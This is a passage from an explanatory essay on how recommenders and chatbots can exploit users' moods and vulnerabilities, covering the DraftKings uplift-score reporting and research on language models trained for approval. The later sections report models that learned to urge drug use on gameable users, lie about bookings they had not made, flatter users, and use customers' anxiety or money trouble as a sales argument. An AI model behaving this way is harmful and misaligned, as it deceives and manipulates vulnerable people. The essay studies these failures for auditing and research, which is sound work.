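The model in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, with its impulsive self and long-run self, shows why behaviour alone can't settle whether a customer is benefiting. Someone scrolls through a feed one item at a time. Each item is worth *v* to the long-run self, on average, until that self has had enough, and the time would be worth *W* per item if spent elsewhere. After each item, the long-run self still wants more with probability *q*. But whenever an item appeals to the impulsive self, which happens with probability *p*, the person carries on regardless. This gives:

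expected length of a visit = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

expected value of a visit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, so Clara wants five items on average. On a calm evening, *p* is 0.2, and she views 5.25 items and gains 4.75. In the paper, *p* describes the content, but it could also rise when she is tired. If it rises to 0.8 on Friday, she views nine items and gains only 1.

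She might also view nine items because the feed is unusually good. If *p* stays at 0.2 and she really wants 8.75 items, the visit is still nine items long but is worth 8.5 to her. The feed records the same length either way. A company that wanted to please her, and took longer visits as a sign of success, could make Friday worse without knowing it. If it could raise *p* freely, visits would be longest at the value where she gained nothing from them, and above that value she would stop visiting.

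The paper also cautions against suppressing everything impulsive, because content that appeals to impulse is sometimes more enjoyable for the long-run self as well. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) conclude that algorithms should infer people's mental states instead of only predicting what they do. A shop that took this advice would have to estimate whether Clara is choosing carefully or clicking mindlessly. That estimate would be very close to the information the shop gave up by deleting her mood score.

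### The objection that all sellers do this

One view is that a recommender that responds to mood is only doing what any good salesperson does. Florists, bartenders and car dealers have always watched their customers' faces, and nobody proposes to ban them from noticing that a customer is sad.

Calo replies that a salesperson can read one customer at a time but can't rebuild the shop around her, while traditional mass advertising reaches millions of people but treats them much the same. Digital systems can adapt to each person on that scale. This may make the practice more powerful, but it doesn't establish which uses are wrong. Calo accepts that nobody should penalise a website for adjusting to a visitor's eyesight, and thinks regulators should step in only where the interests of firm and customer clearly diverge.

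Even then, the harm is open to dispute. An economist might say that a higher price for flowers only moves money from buyer to seller, and that personal pricing makes some things cheaper for other people. Calo concedes that the effects are mixed, but points out that customers who suspect such pricing waste time and money avoiding it, such as by comparing prices across browsers. In a response, Vladeck agrees with most of Calo's argument but thinks regulators could already deal with some of the worst abuses, and some proposed limits on advertising might violate the US Constitution's protection of free speech.

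The charge of paternalism is harder to answer. Someone has to decide that Clara's Friday purchase was a mistake, and it isn't obvious that her judgment when calm should settle the question. People sometimes regret sensible purchases, and they defend foolish ones to avoid feeling foolish. A regulator who judged purchases one by one would often be wrong, and would intrude on Clara's life even when right.

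Martin (2022), in *Manipulation, Privacy, & Choice*, would regulate any firm that knows people's weaknesses and has access to their decisions, so that its interests match theirs, whether or not anyone can show that it manipulated a particular customer. Nobody would have to judge individual purchases or decide what Clara really wanted. But the proposal covers a very large number of firms, and someone would still have to decide when a firm's interests match its customers'.

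The within-person test doesn't show whether a purchase is a good one either. It identifies the offers that change with mood, and the shop could then make those offers the next morning and let customers decide. If they are calm by then, about two of every twelve depleted visitors who would have bought the gadget at night will still buy it. The other ten will keep their money, but those two will have to wait a few hours, which is a real drawback if they needed the gadget that evening.

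## DraftKings and the score for who responds to promotions

DraftKings is an American company that runs sports betting and online casino apps. On 19 September 2026, The New York Times published former employees' accounts of how the company chose which casino customers to tempt with bonuses and free bets. Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026) quotes the main passages.

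One of the former employees, the data analyst Jayden Butts, had the job of testing a new casino model on real customers. Data scientists had trained it on historical data, and each week it used a customer's recent activity to calculate a score that staff called "elasticity". DraftKings marked customers with below-average scores for fewer incentives, which left the "elastic" ones as the targets. Butts said the core question was whether a customer would "give us more than we're giving them", and that if so, the company would "open the floodgates". Tupikova (2026), in *NYT*, dates the model to 2023 and describes it as ranking players by how much they would lose per promotion.

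Online casino games such as blackjack and digital slots bring in a third of DraftKings' revenue, although the company can offer them in only a fraction of the places where it operates.

### How uplift modelling works

A bonus is wasted on someone who would have bet just as much without it. Uplift modelling is a way to avoid this waste. A conversion model predicts how much a customer will spend, while an uplift model predicts how much *more* the customer will spend because of the offer:

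uplift(x) = E[revenue | x, bonus] − E[revenue | x, no bonus]

E stands for the average, and *x* is the customer's recorded activity. The expected net revenue from a promotion is the uplift minus the cost of the bonus.

The company can't observe the same customer both with and without a bonus in the same week, so it has to compare similar customers. The most reliable way is to give the bonus to a random half of them, train one model on each half, and subtract the prediction without the bonus from the prediction with it. Historical data can mislead if staff used to send bonuses to customers who were already betting more, because the estimated effect then includes bets those customers would have placed anyway. A test on real customers can reveal this error.

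In economics, elasticity measures how strongly demand responds to a change in price. The name of DraftKings' score and the question Butts described both suggest that the score estimated uplift or something close to it.

### Why the bonuses can go to people chasing losses

Suppose a casino keeps an average of 5% of what its customers stake. It has 1,000 customers, and each would stake $2,000 this week without a bonus, so the casino would earn $100 from each. This week, 100 of them are chasing losses, or betting more to win back money they have lost. A bonus that costs the casino $20 leads a steady customer to stake another $200 and a customer who is chasing losses to stake another $1,200.

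| | Steady customer | Customer chasing losses |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue without the bonus | $100 | $100 |
| Revenue with the bonus | $110 | $160 |
| Uplift | $10 | $60 |
| Net revenue after the $20 cost | −$10 | $40 |

Sending the bonus to everyone would lose the casino $5,000. Ranking customers by ordinary spending would not help, because all 1,000 spend the same amount without a bonus.

The casino has no record of who is chasing losses, but it does record deposits. Suppose 70% of the customers who are chasing losses made at least three deposits within minutes of losing a bet, and so did 10% of the steady ones. That makes 70 customers of the first kind and 90 of the second. The average uplift among these 160 people is:

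(70 × $60 + 90 × $10) ÷ 160 = $31.88

After the cost of the bonus, the casino earns $11.88 from each of the 160 customers and loses $8.21 on each of the other 840. A model trained on a randomised test would produce both figures from deposits, bonuses and revenue alone. The casino does best by sending the bonus only to the 160, which earns $1,900 and reaches 70% of the people chasing losses and 10% of everyone else. Dividing customers at the average score of −$5 would produce the same two groups.

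The mechanism is the same as in the imaginary shop, where a model trained on sales records learned to single out depleted visitors, but uplift brings it closer to exploitation. An ordinary conversion model gives high scores to people who would have bought anyway, whereas an uplift model gives high scores to people whose behaviour the offer changes.

Ranking by net revenue also favours people who lose a larger share of what they stake. If the customers chasing losses played a game in which the casino keeps only 1%, their extra $1,200 in stakes would bring in $12, which is less than the bonus cost. In a game where it keeps 8%, the same stakes would bring in $96. In sports betting, where skill matters more, the ranking would favour people who are bad at predicting results. A model that ranks customers by net revenue can therefore pick out likely losers even if nobody designed it to do so.

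### What a high score does not show

People respond to bonuses for many reasons, such as having a week off work or enjoying a bargain. If the 100 responsive customers in the example were on holiday instead of chasing losses, but their pattern of deposits was the same, the model would give them the same scores and the casino would send them the same bonuses.

Even chasing losses does not identify a person's mood, because people may do it while anxious, excited or just stubborn. Nobody has published an analysis measuring how DraftKings' customers felt when their scores rose or when bonuses arrived. The former employees' accounts are evidence that the company targeted people by how they responded to promotions and how much they were likely to lose. It plausibly targeted people in distress as a result, but that remains an inference.

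A score that changes once a week is also too slow to reflect a single bad evening like Clara's Tuesday. It could rise during a losing streak of several days, and could stay high for months in someone with a lasting gambling problem. In the second case, the company would be responding to something closer to a trait than to a passing state, and the within-person test from the previous section could miss that response.

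### The company's defence of its marketing

Lori Kalani, DraftKings' chief responsible gambling officer, told the Times that the tools were no different from those other companies use to market their products and win customers. She did not deny that the tools existed, so the existence of some such scoring is among the better-documented parts of the story. In *DraftKings Is Using AI to Supercharge the Harms of Online Behavioral Advertising*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Nishar (2026) also treats the system as ordinary behavioural advertising, but concludes that governments should ban all such advertising.

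Kalani is right about the method. Retailers and phone companies also use uplift models, and the arithmetic is the same whatever they sell. But a casino's revenue is its customers' losses, so the $40 the imaginary casino gains from each customer chasing losses is $40 that customer can expect to lose.

She replies that customers who bet within their means are paying for entertainment. That is a good description of someone who spends $110 on a week of blackjack and enjoys it, but a much worse one of someone betting to win back the rent. A score based on net revenue gives the company no reason to treat the two differently.

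Two other former employees told the Times they had warned that such targeting could exploit problem gamblers, and were instructed not to put protections in place. This allegation is more serious than the existence of the score, and it rests on their word.

### The harm model that DraftKings shelved

Another team at DraftKings used customer data to predict who might become a problem gambler. Jake Shannin, a team member, told the Times that even simple rules did better than guessing at predicting which customers would later need help. In early 2025 the team prepared to present the model to company officials, including Kalani, but Shannin said the meeting was cancelled on the day. Two former employees said the company had also shelved two other attempts to build similar algorithms.

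Kalani confirmed that DraftKings had chosen not to use predictive technology for problem gambling. She said the company's leaders made a "collective decision" because "we evaluated that it wasn't evidence-based", and that they considered the existing system a "better methodology". The two sides disagree about whether the predictive models were good enough.

A model can do better than guessing and still be wrong about most of the customers it flags. Suppose 2% of customers will need an intervention, and a model flags 70% of them along with 10% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 customers, it flags 140 who will need help and 980 who won't, so seven out of eight warnings are false alarms. A company that closed every flagged account would shut out many people who were gambling without trouble.

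But a company can respond to a warning more mildly, such as by not sending a bonus that week. A customer flagged by mistake then misses out on a free bet. The imaginary casino's promotion model is also wrong more often than right, since 90 of the 160 people who receive the bonus are not chasing losses. It still makes money because each of those mistakes costs only $10. How accurate a model has to be depends on how the company uses it, so a model too weak to justify closing accounts may be good enough to decide who shouldn't get a promotion.

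The decision also had an effect similar to unawareness. DraftKings had no estimate of harm that it could use to keep vulnerable customers off its promotion lists. But the promotion model could keep learning from customers' behaviour, in which Shannin's team had found signs of harm.

### A reporter who bet like a problem gambler

A week after the Times report, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published a test of DraftKings from the customer's side. In *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP*, Pearson and Alcantara (2026) describe ten weeks in which Pearson imitated someone losing control. He took advice from addiction specialists, recovering gambling addicts and professional bettors (ProPublica, *Our Reporter Spent 10 Weeks Gambling on DraftKings*, 2026). He had more than $20,000 of ProPublica's money, began around the basketball playoffs and also used FanDuel,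 DraftKings' largest rival (Pearson, Riordan Seville and Sussman, *Inside Our $22K Sports Betting Experiment*, 2026). He bet at all hours, raised his stakes and chased his losses with bigger bets.

About a week in, Pearson lost nearly $1,800 on basketball in one night. The next day, DraftKings invited him to try out for its VIP programme, which gives favoured customers extra promotions and a personal host. He received his first "responsible gaming" message after he had lost thousands, and DraftKings sent it because the law required it, not because of how he was betting. Novaknown's *DraftKings Gave a VIP $1,250 in Betting Credits After a Gambling Cool-Off* (2026) reports that on 7 May the app showed him a responsible-gaming prompt, then promoted live baseball bets hours later. DraftKings admitted him to the VIP programme that month, and his losses at DraftKings eventually reached $10,000.

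Pearson's records are good evidence of what DraftKings sent him, but they can't show why. The VIP invitation may have been a response to his chasing losses or just to his heavy spending, which any loyalty scheme rewards. He received an offer to boost his tennis winnings while placing 64 bets on the French Open in two hours, but many other customers may have received the same offer that day. To separate these explanations, ProPublica would have needed records from several customers who chased losses and several who lost the same amounts in a steadier pattern.

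The test is also weak evidence about emotional state, because Pearson was playing a role and betting his employer's money. If the app did respond to his betting pattern, it responded to behaviour that usually accompanies distress, though he may not have been distressed.

*He Lost Everything Betting on Sports — Except for VIP Perks at DraftKings* (Pearson, Simani and Park, 2026), a later ProPublica article, describes Joe Early, who lost more than $100,000 in two years and rose to the second-highest VIP level. Soon after he joined, a DraftKings representative contacted him three times to invite him to try the programme. DraftKings said it had sent him hundreds of responsible-gaming messages. Early, now in recovery, does not remember any of them interrupting his betting and suggested that they were lost among the promotions. Like Pearson's test, this is one person's experience, but in both accounts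 the same customer received warnings and promotions at the same time.

### FanDuel and customers who take a break

On 20 September 2026, CBS News broadcast a former FanDuel employee's account of similar practices. He said FanDuel had used customer data to find people who were taking a break from gambling and entice them back. He also said the company did not cut off problem gamblers, because colleagues did not want to slow their betting.

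Most businesses routinely try to win back lapsed customers, but a gambler's break can mean that they have lost interest or that they are trying to stop. A record of inactivity looks the same in both cases. A model trained on who returns after a free bet could learn to favour people who are trying to stop if they find the offer harder to resist. The employee's account doesn't establish that FanDuel's system did this.

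Joe Maloney, president of the Sports Betting Alliance, a trade group, told CBS that problem gamblers are rare and that FanDuel lets customers limit their bets and deposits. But ProPublica cites a 2024 study from Connecticut which found that a small group of problem gamblers accounted for 51% of the state's sports betting revenue.

Voluntary limits also work only if customers set them, and few do. DraftKings (2025) reported that 5.56% of its Massachusetts customers had a limit of any kind in the third quarter of 2025. Most of those had a deposit limit, and only 0.15% of all its customers there had a loss limit.

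### Lawsuits and inquiries

Several customers have sued DraftKings. *Bettor Sues DraftKings, Alleging Its AI Model Steered Promotions to Likely Losers* (Tupikova, 2026) describes the case closest to the Times report, a proposed class action in federal court in Boston. The plaintiff accuses DraftKings of using customers' data to find the gamblers most likely to lose and then sending them more promotions. Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges* summarises the claim similarly. These are allegations, and they add little independent evidence because they closely follow the Times's reporting.

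Other suits concern VIP programmes. In Philadelphia, two plaintiffs allege that FanDuel and DraftKings deliberately use their products and VIP services to maximise addiction. One of them, a man named Thompson, says he lost nearly $2 million (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

According to Front Office Sports, an earlier complaint by a psychiatrist named Fischer alleges that after DraftKings made her a VIP in December 2022, she made 446 deposits between 1 January and 2 April, almost five a day. She says the deposits totalled more than $208,000 and that she lost over $153,000. She argues that the company's own transaction records showed a pattern only an addicted gambler could produce. The Wall Street Journal's *A Psychiatrist Tried to Quit Gambling* (2025) reported that gambling companies tracked the ups and downs of her betting and gave her bonus credits to keep her playing.

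Within days of the Times report, the Massachusetts Gaming Commission told its staff to question DraftKings and to survey how its licensees use AI (Tupikova, *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report*, 2026). By early October, regulators in Maine were also monitoring the matter, and DraftKings was denying wrongdoing (ReadWrite, *DraftKings AI*, 2026).

Louisiana's Gaming Control Board went further on 15 October, when it postponed renewing DraftKings' five-year licence and gave the company a four-month permit while investigators look into the reports. The board also had unrelated concerns about paperwork (Pearson, 2026, *Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings*). Ohio's regulators have proposed limiting when betting apps can send advertisements to customers who have opted into responsible-gaming tools. If Ohio's customers use those tools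 as rarely as customers in Massachusetts set limits, the rule would not change the promotions most of them receive.

Three Democrats in Congress, including Senator Richard Blumenthal, had been questioning FanDuel about its VIP programme since August. They asked for copies of the 30 personalised celebrity videos the company had sent to VIP customers, according to Tupikova (2026) in *Lawmakers Demand FanDuel Hand Over the 30 Celebrity Videos*. Tupikova (2026) reported in *Blumenthal Widens VIP Probe to Sportsbooks, Kalshi and Polymarket* that they extended the inquiry in October to DraftKings, three other sportsbooks and the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket.

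In its November reply, DraftKings denied targeting customers who are likely to lose, but withheld figures on losses and revenue (Tupikova, 2026, *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors*). It also said its VIP programme does not target problem gamblers, and pointed to safeguards, checks on VIP hosts and limits on its use of AI (Mitic, 2026, *DraftKings Rejects VIP Targeting Claims in Congress Reply*).

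The first denial conflicts with Butts's account of the casino model, but it could still be sincere if DraftKings means that nobody set out to find losing customers. Nobody did in the imaginary casino, yet 70% of the people chasing losses received the bonus, compared with 10% of the others. The second denial is consistent with Butts's account, because a company can keep problem gamblers out of its VIP programme and still rank other customers by how much they will lose per bonus.

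The withheld figures would help settle the matter, and regulators could also test it without measuring anyone's mood. In Massachusetts in the third quarter of 2025, DraftKings counted 1,446 "cool-offs", in which customers temporarily block themselves from betting. A regulator could obtain those customers' elasticity scores and promotions for the weeks before they stopped, and compare them with those of customers who lost similar amounts but took no break. If the first group received more bonuses, the company's promotions were concentrated on people close to deciding they needed to stop.

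## Language models that learned which users to manipulate

Researchers can retrain a chatbot on different simulated users to see what it learns, an experiment nobody outside DraftKings can run on its promotion model. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to win its users' approval. When a few of the users approved of harmful advice, the model learned to give it to them and behaved normally with everyone else.

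### Training a chatbot on approval

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to avoid harmful replies. They gave it four roles: a therapy chatbot, a booking assistant whose booking tool always failed, an adviser to people considering something risky, and a partner for political discussion. Another language model generated roughly 130,000 opening situations. Other models simulated the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

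The researchers trained the model in rounds. In each round, they marked the top-rated sixteenth of conversations with a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth with a thumbs-down. They then adjusted the model to make replies like those marked thumbs-up more likely and replies like those marked thumbs-down less likely, and began the next round with the adjusted model.

At first, all the users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Within a few rounds, the therapy chatbot was encouraging drug use and theft, and the booking assistant was reporting bookings it had not made. Harmful behaviour also increased in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with more than three times as many parameters as the Llama model.

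The researchers then mixed gameable and ordinary users in the therapy setting. Gameable users wanted the chatbot to endorse a harmful plan, such as overspending, while ordinary users preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans almost as often as when gameable users made up a larger share. The other 98% got much the same advice as before training.

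One test gave a model trained with 10% gameable users two versions of a fictional restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was tempted to take some to get through the week. The versions differed only in two lines about his character. When these lines described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him to take the drug. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it suggested exercise or meditation. The model must therefore have used the information about his character.

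### How the model learned whom to target

Nobody instructed the model to treat users differently. It could learn to do so in four steps:

1. The model's replies vary at random, so some are slightly more encouraging than others.
2. Gameable users give the encouraging replies higher ratings, and ordinary users give them lower ones.
3. Training makes encouragement more likely in conversations that resemble those with gameable users, and less likely in the rest.
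4. The next round starts from the adjusted model, so its most encouraging replies are more extreme than before.

Like the imaginary shop's sales log, the ratings don't label the user's type. The model only needs a cue in the conversation that tends to go with high ratings for encouragement.

In the main experiment, however, that something was close to a vulnerability field. Each conversation began with notes about the user, presented as the chatbot's memory, and the notes on gameable users implied that they were gullible or easily convinced. A company could delete such notes. Williams and colleagues therefore ran variants in which half the users were gameable and the cues were different:

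| What the model could use to tell users apart | Result |
|---|---|
| Fairly clear hints in the opening message, no notes | It learned harmful behaviour faster than with the original notes |
| Faint hints in the opening message, no notes | It struggled after one message but had no trouble after two turns |
| Identical openings, no notes | 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, and 20% of those with ordinary users |
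| Notes mentioning red objects for gameable users and blue ones for the others | It learned harmful behaviour faster than with the original notes |

The variant with identical openings is the most relevant to a company that has deleted its mood data. The model could tell users apart only by how they responded during the conversation, much as a shop can learn about a visitor from whether they buy the first gadget it shows them. The model also made many mistakes, since one in five conversations with ordinary users was harmful.

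None of these variants combined hidden cues with a small minority of gameable users, which would be a much harder problem. As with the shop's impulse offer, harmful advice raises the expected reward only if the user is likely enough to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, a cue ten times as common among them as among others raises that probability to only 17%. The 2% result therefore probably depended on the clear cues in the notes.

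### Where the comparison with a shop breaks down

In the experiment, as in a commercial recommender, training favours whatever gets the best response from people, and average results can look fine while a small group gets much worse treatment.

But the researchers decided in advance that some users would reward harmful advice, just as the shop example assumed that depleted visitors buy more gadgets. The experiment shows what a model can learn if people differ in this way, but it doesn't measure how many real people do. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the simulation are unrealistic, but argue that it is enough for a small share of real users to respond like the gameable ones.

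The chatbot's cues were also much easier to read than those in a shop's logs. A person who tells a therapy chatbot about a gambling problem reveals far more than someone who scrolls quickly past lamps. The phone studies found only weak traces of passing moods in ordinary behaviour, so a recommender may have too little information to target people as precisely as the chatbot did.

Most of the cues described lasting traits. After a talk on the work, someone asked whether a passing state could also make a person easier to game, since a hungry person is more likely to say yes to bacon. Carroll, in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, answered that the simulation had used character traits. So the model learned to target people with lasting vulnerabilities, like Omar, more than people having a bad evening, like Clara.

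A chatbot can also do more than a recommender with what it learns, because it can write a new argument for each person instead of choosing among existing products.

### Why filtering the training data didn't work

Williams and colleagues tried adding safety data, which are examples of replies that people or other models had already judged harmless or harmful. This barely reduced the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. But it improved the models' scores on standard tests of flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

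The tests missed the targeting even without the added safety data. After training with 2% gameable users, the model scored the same as before because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered its harmful behaviour. When a reader suggested adding those cues, one of the researchers expected much worse scores. Similarly, an auditor would have to test a recommender with the behaviour of people in distress, not just that of an average customer.

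The researchers also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but no version of the filter worked reliably. The booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking, for example by warning one that watching subtitled films can be tiring. The filter often missed this subtler manipulation.

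In the therapy setting, the filter recognised most of the harmful replies, but the model learned to produce them anyway. In a blog post also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers attribute this to mildly encouraging replies, which passed the filter and still earned higher ratings than cautious ones. The model extended the pattern to extreme replies that it had never seen rewarded. By the end, the filter was rejecting almost every therapy conversation.

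The same filter would have blocked most of those replies if the researchers had used it to screen replies before users saw them. A shop could likewise check each offer before showing it, which may work better than removing suspicious sales from the training data.

### Whether real users reward harmful replies

A few months after the experiment, a similar training signal contributed to a problem in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Its tests had looked good,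 and users in a small trial had liked the new version. OpenAI did not report whether the model treated vulnerable users worse than others, so the episode supports the general concern about training on approval but not the finding about targeting.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related patterns in a sample of 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as several personal crises at once. That share is much smaller than 2%, but it amounts to about 5,000 conversations. Williams and colleagues suspect that the number of examples matters more than their share. If so, a popular chatbot would have plenty of examples to learn from, provided that vulnerable users also reward different replies from those other users reward.

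In a separate set of user-rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or taking over their personal decisions. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted on the chatbot's words against their own values, often with regret. But ratings stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they had not noticed that the beliefs were false. These comparisons do not show how the same person would have rated a better reply.

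Companies can also train on a signal that is harder to game than raw approval. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On 360 prompts designed to invite problematic replies, picking the replies it scored highest had little effect on the problem.

### Newer models with something to sell

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied a setting closer to retail, training models to write sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. Real people also chose one trained Llama model's pitches over the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6% after training. The model had no information about individual customers, so it could learn to mislead people in general but not to target particular customers.

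The best evidence on how more recent models treat distressed customers comes from *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (November 2026), in which Jiang, Li and colleagues tested 15 models as customer-service assistants. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended, such as a $420 refund over a $150 travel voucher. They then instructed the model to promote the other option and compared its replies to customers whose messages differed in one sentence. For example, one customer said they were too anxious to think straight and the other said they were calm. They counted a reply as exploitative if it used the customer's situation as a reason to take the promoted option or to decide quickly.

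Fourteen of the models promoted the option, and 12 exploited distress or money trouble, although their basic instructions did not mention either. Across the nine models with publicly available weights, the instruction raised the rate of exploitative replies by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. For customers short of money, the difference was 10.4 points. For Gemini-3.6-Flash, the newest Google model in the test, the differences were 19.4 and 21.6 points.

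OpenAI's models improved sharply between generations. GPT-4.1-mini behaved like most of the other models. GPT-5.4-mini promoted the option in 31% of replies, but the instruction raised exploitation less for customers short of money than for those with plenty. GPT-6.1-sol promoted it in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction. The study did not include Claude models.

The anxious customers in this study are more like people in a passing mood than the gullible users in the 2024 study are. But the models were given their sales goal in an instruction rather than learning it from rewards. The results show that many recent models can use a customer's distress as a sales argument without further training, but not whether GPT-6.1-sol would still resist after several rounds of training on sales or approval.

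Jiang and colleagues also measured only what the assistants wrote, not what customers did. This matters because *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which reports experiments with 10,101 people, found that how often a model tries to manipulate people does not reliably predict how well it succeeds.

A chatbot's manipulation can often be detected from its words. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that distinguished exploitative sales talk from ordinary sales talk with 79% accuracy using only the chatbot's reply, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 83% when the detectors were also given the customer's message. An auditor can't detect exploitation this way in a recommender that only shows a gadget, because the same gadget appears on the screen whatever the reason for showing it.

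### What models encode about their users

Williams and colleagues studied the model's replies and written reasoning, which do not show how it represented gameable users internally. Other researchers have used probes to study how models represent users. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) reports probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of a Llama 2 model. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate when the researchers first prompted the model with a question about the user. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) describes similar probes in newer open models and examines how stereotyped cues, such as a liking for beer, affect what the models infer.

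High probe accuracy does not prove that a model has built up a picture of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the 2024 probes with a simple program that counted words and short strings of letters in the conversations, without using a language model. The program matched the probe's 98% accuracy for age and scored 92% for gender, against the probe's 94%. The probes may therefore have picked up little more than the users' wording. The model could still have an internal picture of its users, but testing for one would require conversations whose wording does not reveal these traits.

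Tracing a model's calculations can provide stronger evidence. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) follows the individual units involved when a model guesses a user's gender from hobbies such as weightlifting. The experiment prompted the model to fill in a user profile, so the result does not show that it makes the same guess when someone just asks for advice.

All four studies concern lasting characteristics, and a passing mood may be harder to find. A probe for anxiety could score well just by detecting the word "anxious". A more demanding test would use messages from the same person on good and bad days, with every mention of feelings removed, and check whether the probe still did better than a word count.

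## Measuring how much mood is left in a user representation

Researchers' probes of chatbots may have detected the users' wording rather than a representation of the user. A probe of a recommender can similarly detect who the customer is rather than the customer's mood. To measure how much mood information its recommender still holds, a company needs customers' own reports of how they felt at known times, and several controls.

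### Matching reports to representations

The measurement has four steps:

1. Customers who have agreed to take part answer a short question about how they feel, several times a week and at different hours.
2. The company freezes the recommender, meaning that it stops all training until the study ends. Retraining can change what each number in a user representation stands for, so a probe that works on Monday's version may fail on Tuesday's.
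3. Just before each question appears, the company saves the customer's user representation.
4. An auditor trains probes to predict the answers from the saved representations.

Because moods pass, it matters when the auditor saves the user representation. *LUMOS* (2025) describes a system that refreshes its representations every day, partly so that companies can tailor offers to a user's current state. A quarrel at six in the evening cannot affect a representation computed that morning. If the recommender also uses clicks from the current visit, the auditor has to save those too, or the test will miss the most recent evidence of mood. A representation saved after the customer reports their mood may include purchases they had not yet made at the time of the report. Zhang and colleagues avoided this in their phone study by using only data from before each question, including summaries of the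 previous 15 and 30 minutes.

### Controls

The auditor tests each probe on people who were not in its training data. *FedAU2* (2025) used a strict version of this split, training a classifier on 20% of a recommender's users and testing it on the other 80%.

People also differ in their usual mood, so the auditor subtracts each person's average from both sides:

change in mood = report − the person's average report

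change in representation = representation − the person's average representation

For someone in the test group, the auditor can compute the averages from the first week and run the test on later weeks. The score then shows whether the representation changes with a passing mood, like Clara's. If the averages aren't subtracted, the probe also detects lasting distress, like Omar's, so the auditor should report both scores.

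Another control checks how well a probe can do by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read grammatical tags, such as noun or verb, from a language model. They also gave every word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed on these tags only by memorising which tag went with each word. A simple linear probe was right on 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones. A small neural network was right on 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the network could have got most of its score by memorising.

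In a mood study, the auditor can assign random labels by customer instead of by word, giving each customer one random mood for all their reports. A probe that predicts this mood on later visits must be relying on customer identity. The auditor can also shuffle each customer's real reports among that customer's own visits, which preserves their average mood but no longer matches each report to the visit when it was made. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applied both controls to language models, using position in a chain of reasoning in place of the customer. Probes trained on the real labels had an AUROC that was on average 0.28 higher in one model and 0.26 higher in another than probes trained on labels shuffled within each position, so their predictions relied on more than position.

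A probe should also predict mood better than a simple baseline, such as the hour, the weekday and the time since the last visit. *Conditional probing* (2021) proposes training one probe on the baseline plus the representation and another on the baseline plus zeros. Both probes are the same size, so the difference in their performance shows what the representation adds.

Finally, the auditor tries probes of increasing power, from linear models to larger neural networks. The strongest probe should be at least as capable as the part of the recommender that reads the representation. Otherwise, the recommender may use information that the probe can't detect.

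### The shop's information in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty about a visitor's state *S*, or its entropy, is:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit. In the imaginary shop, where 20% of visitors are depleted, the uncertainty is 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.72 bits. The mutual information between mood and the shop's signals *X* is the average amount of this uncertainty that the signals remove:

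I(S; X) = H(S) − H(S | X)

| Signals that fire | Share of visits | Probability that the visitor is depleted | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 0.4% | 0.04 bits |
| One | 32.6% | 5.9% | 0.32 bits |
| Two | 15.4% | 50.0% | 1.00 bits |
| Three | 10.9% | 94.1% | 0.32 bits |

The signals reduce the average uncertainty about mood from 0.72 bits to 0.31, a drop of 0.41 bits, or 57%, although they recovered 72% of the money the shop could gain from knowing mood. The shop needs to know only whether the probability is above 30%, so some of the remaining uncertainty does not reduce its earnings.

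These figures also show redundant encoding. The late hour alone provides 0.18 bits. If the shop deletes it, the other two signals still provide 0.32 bits, rather than the 0.23 left by subtracting 0.18 from the total, because they carry some of the same information as the hour.

Mutual information assumes unlimited ability to decode the data. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted message in code. It contains the enemy's plans, but they are no use to someone who can't break the code. Their measure, V-information, counts only what a chosen set of models *V* can extract:

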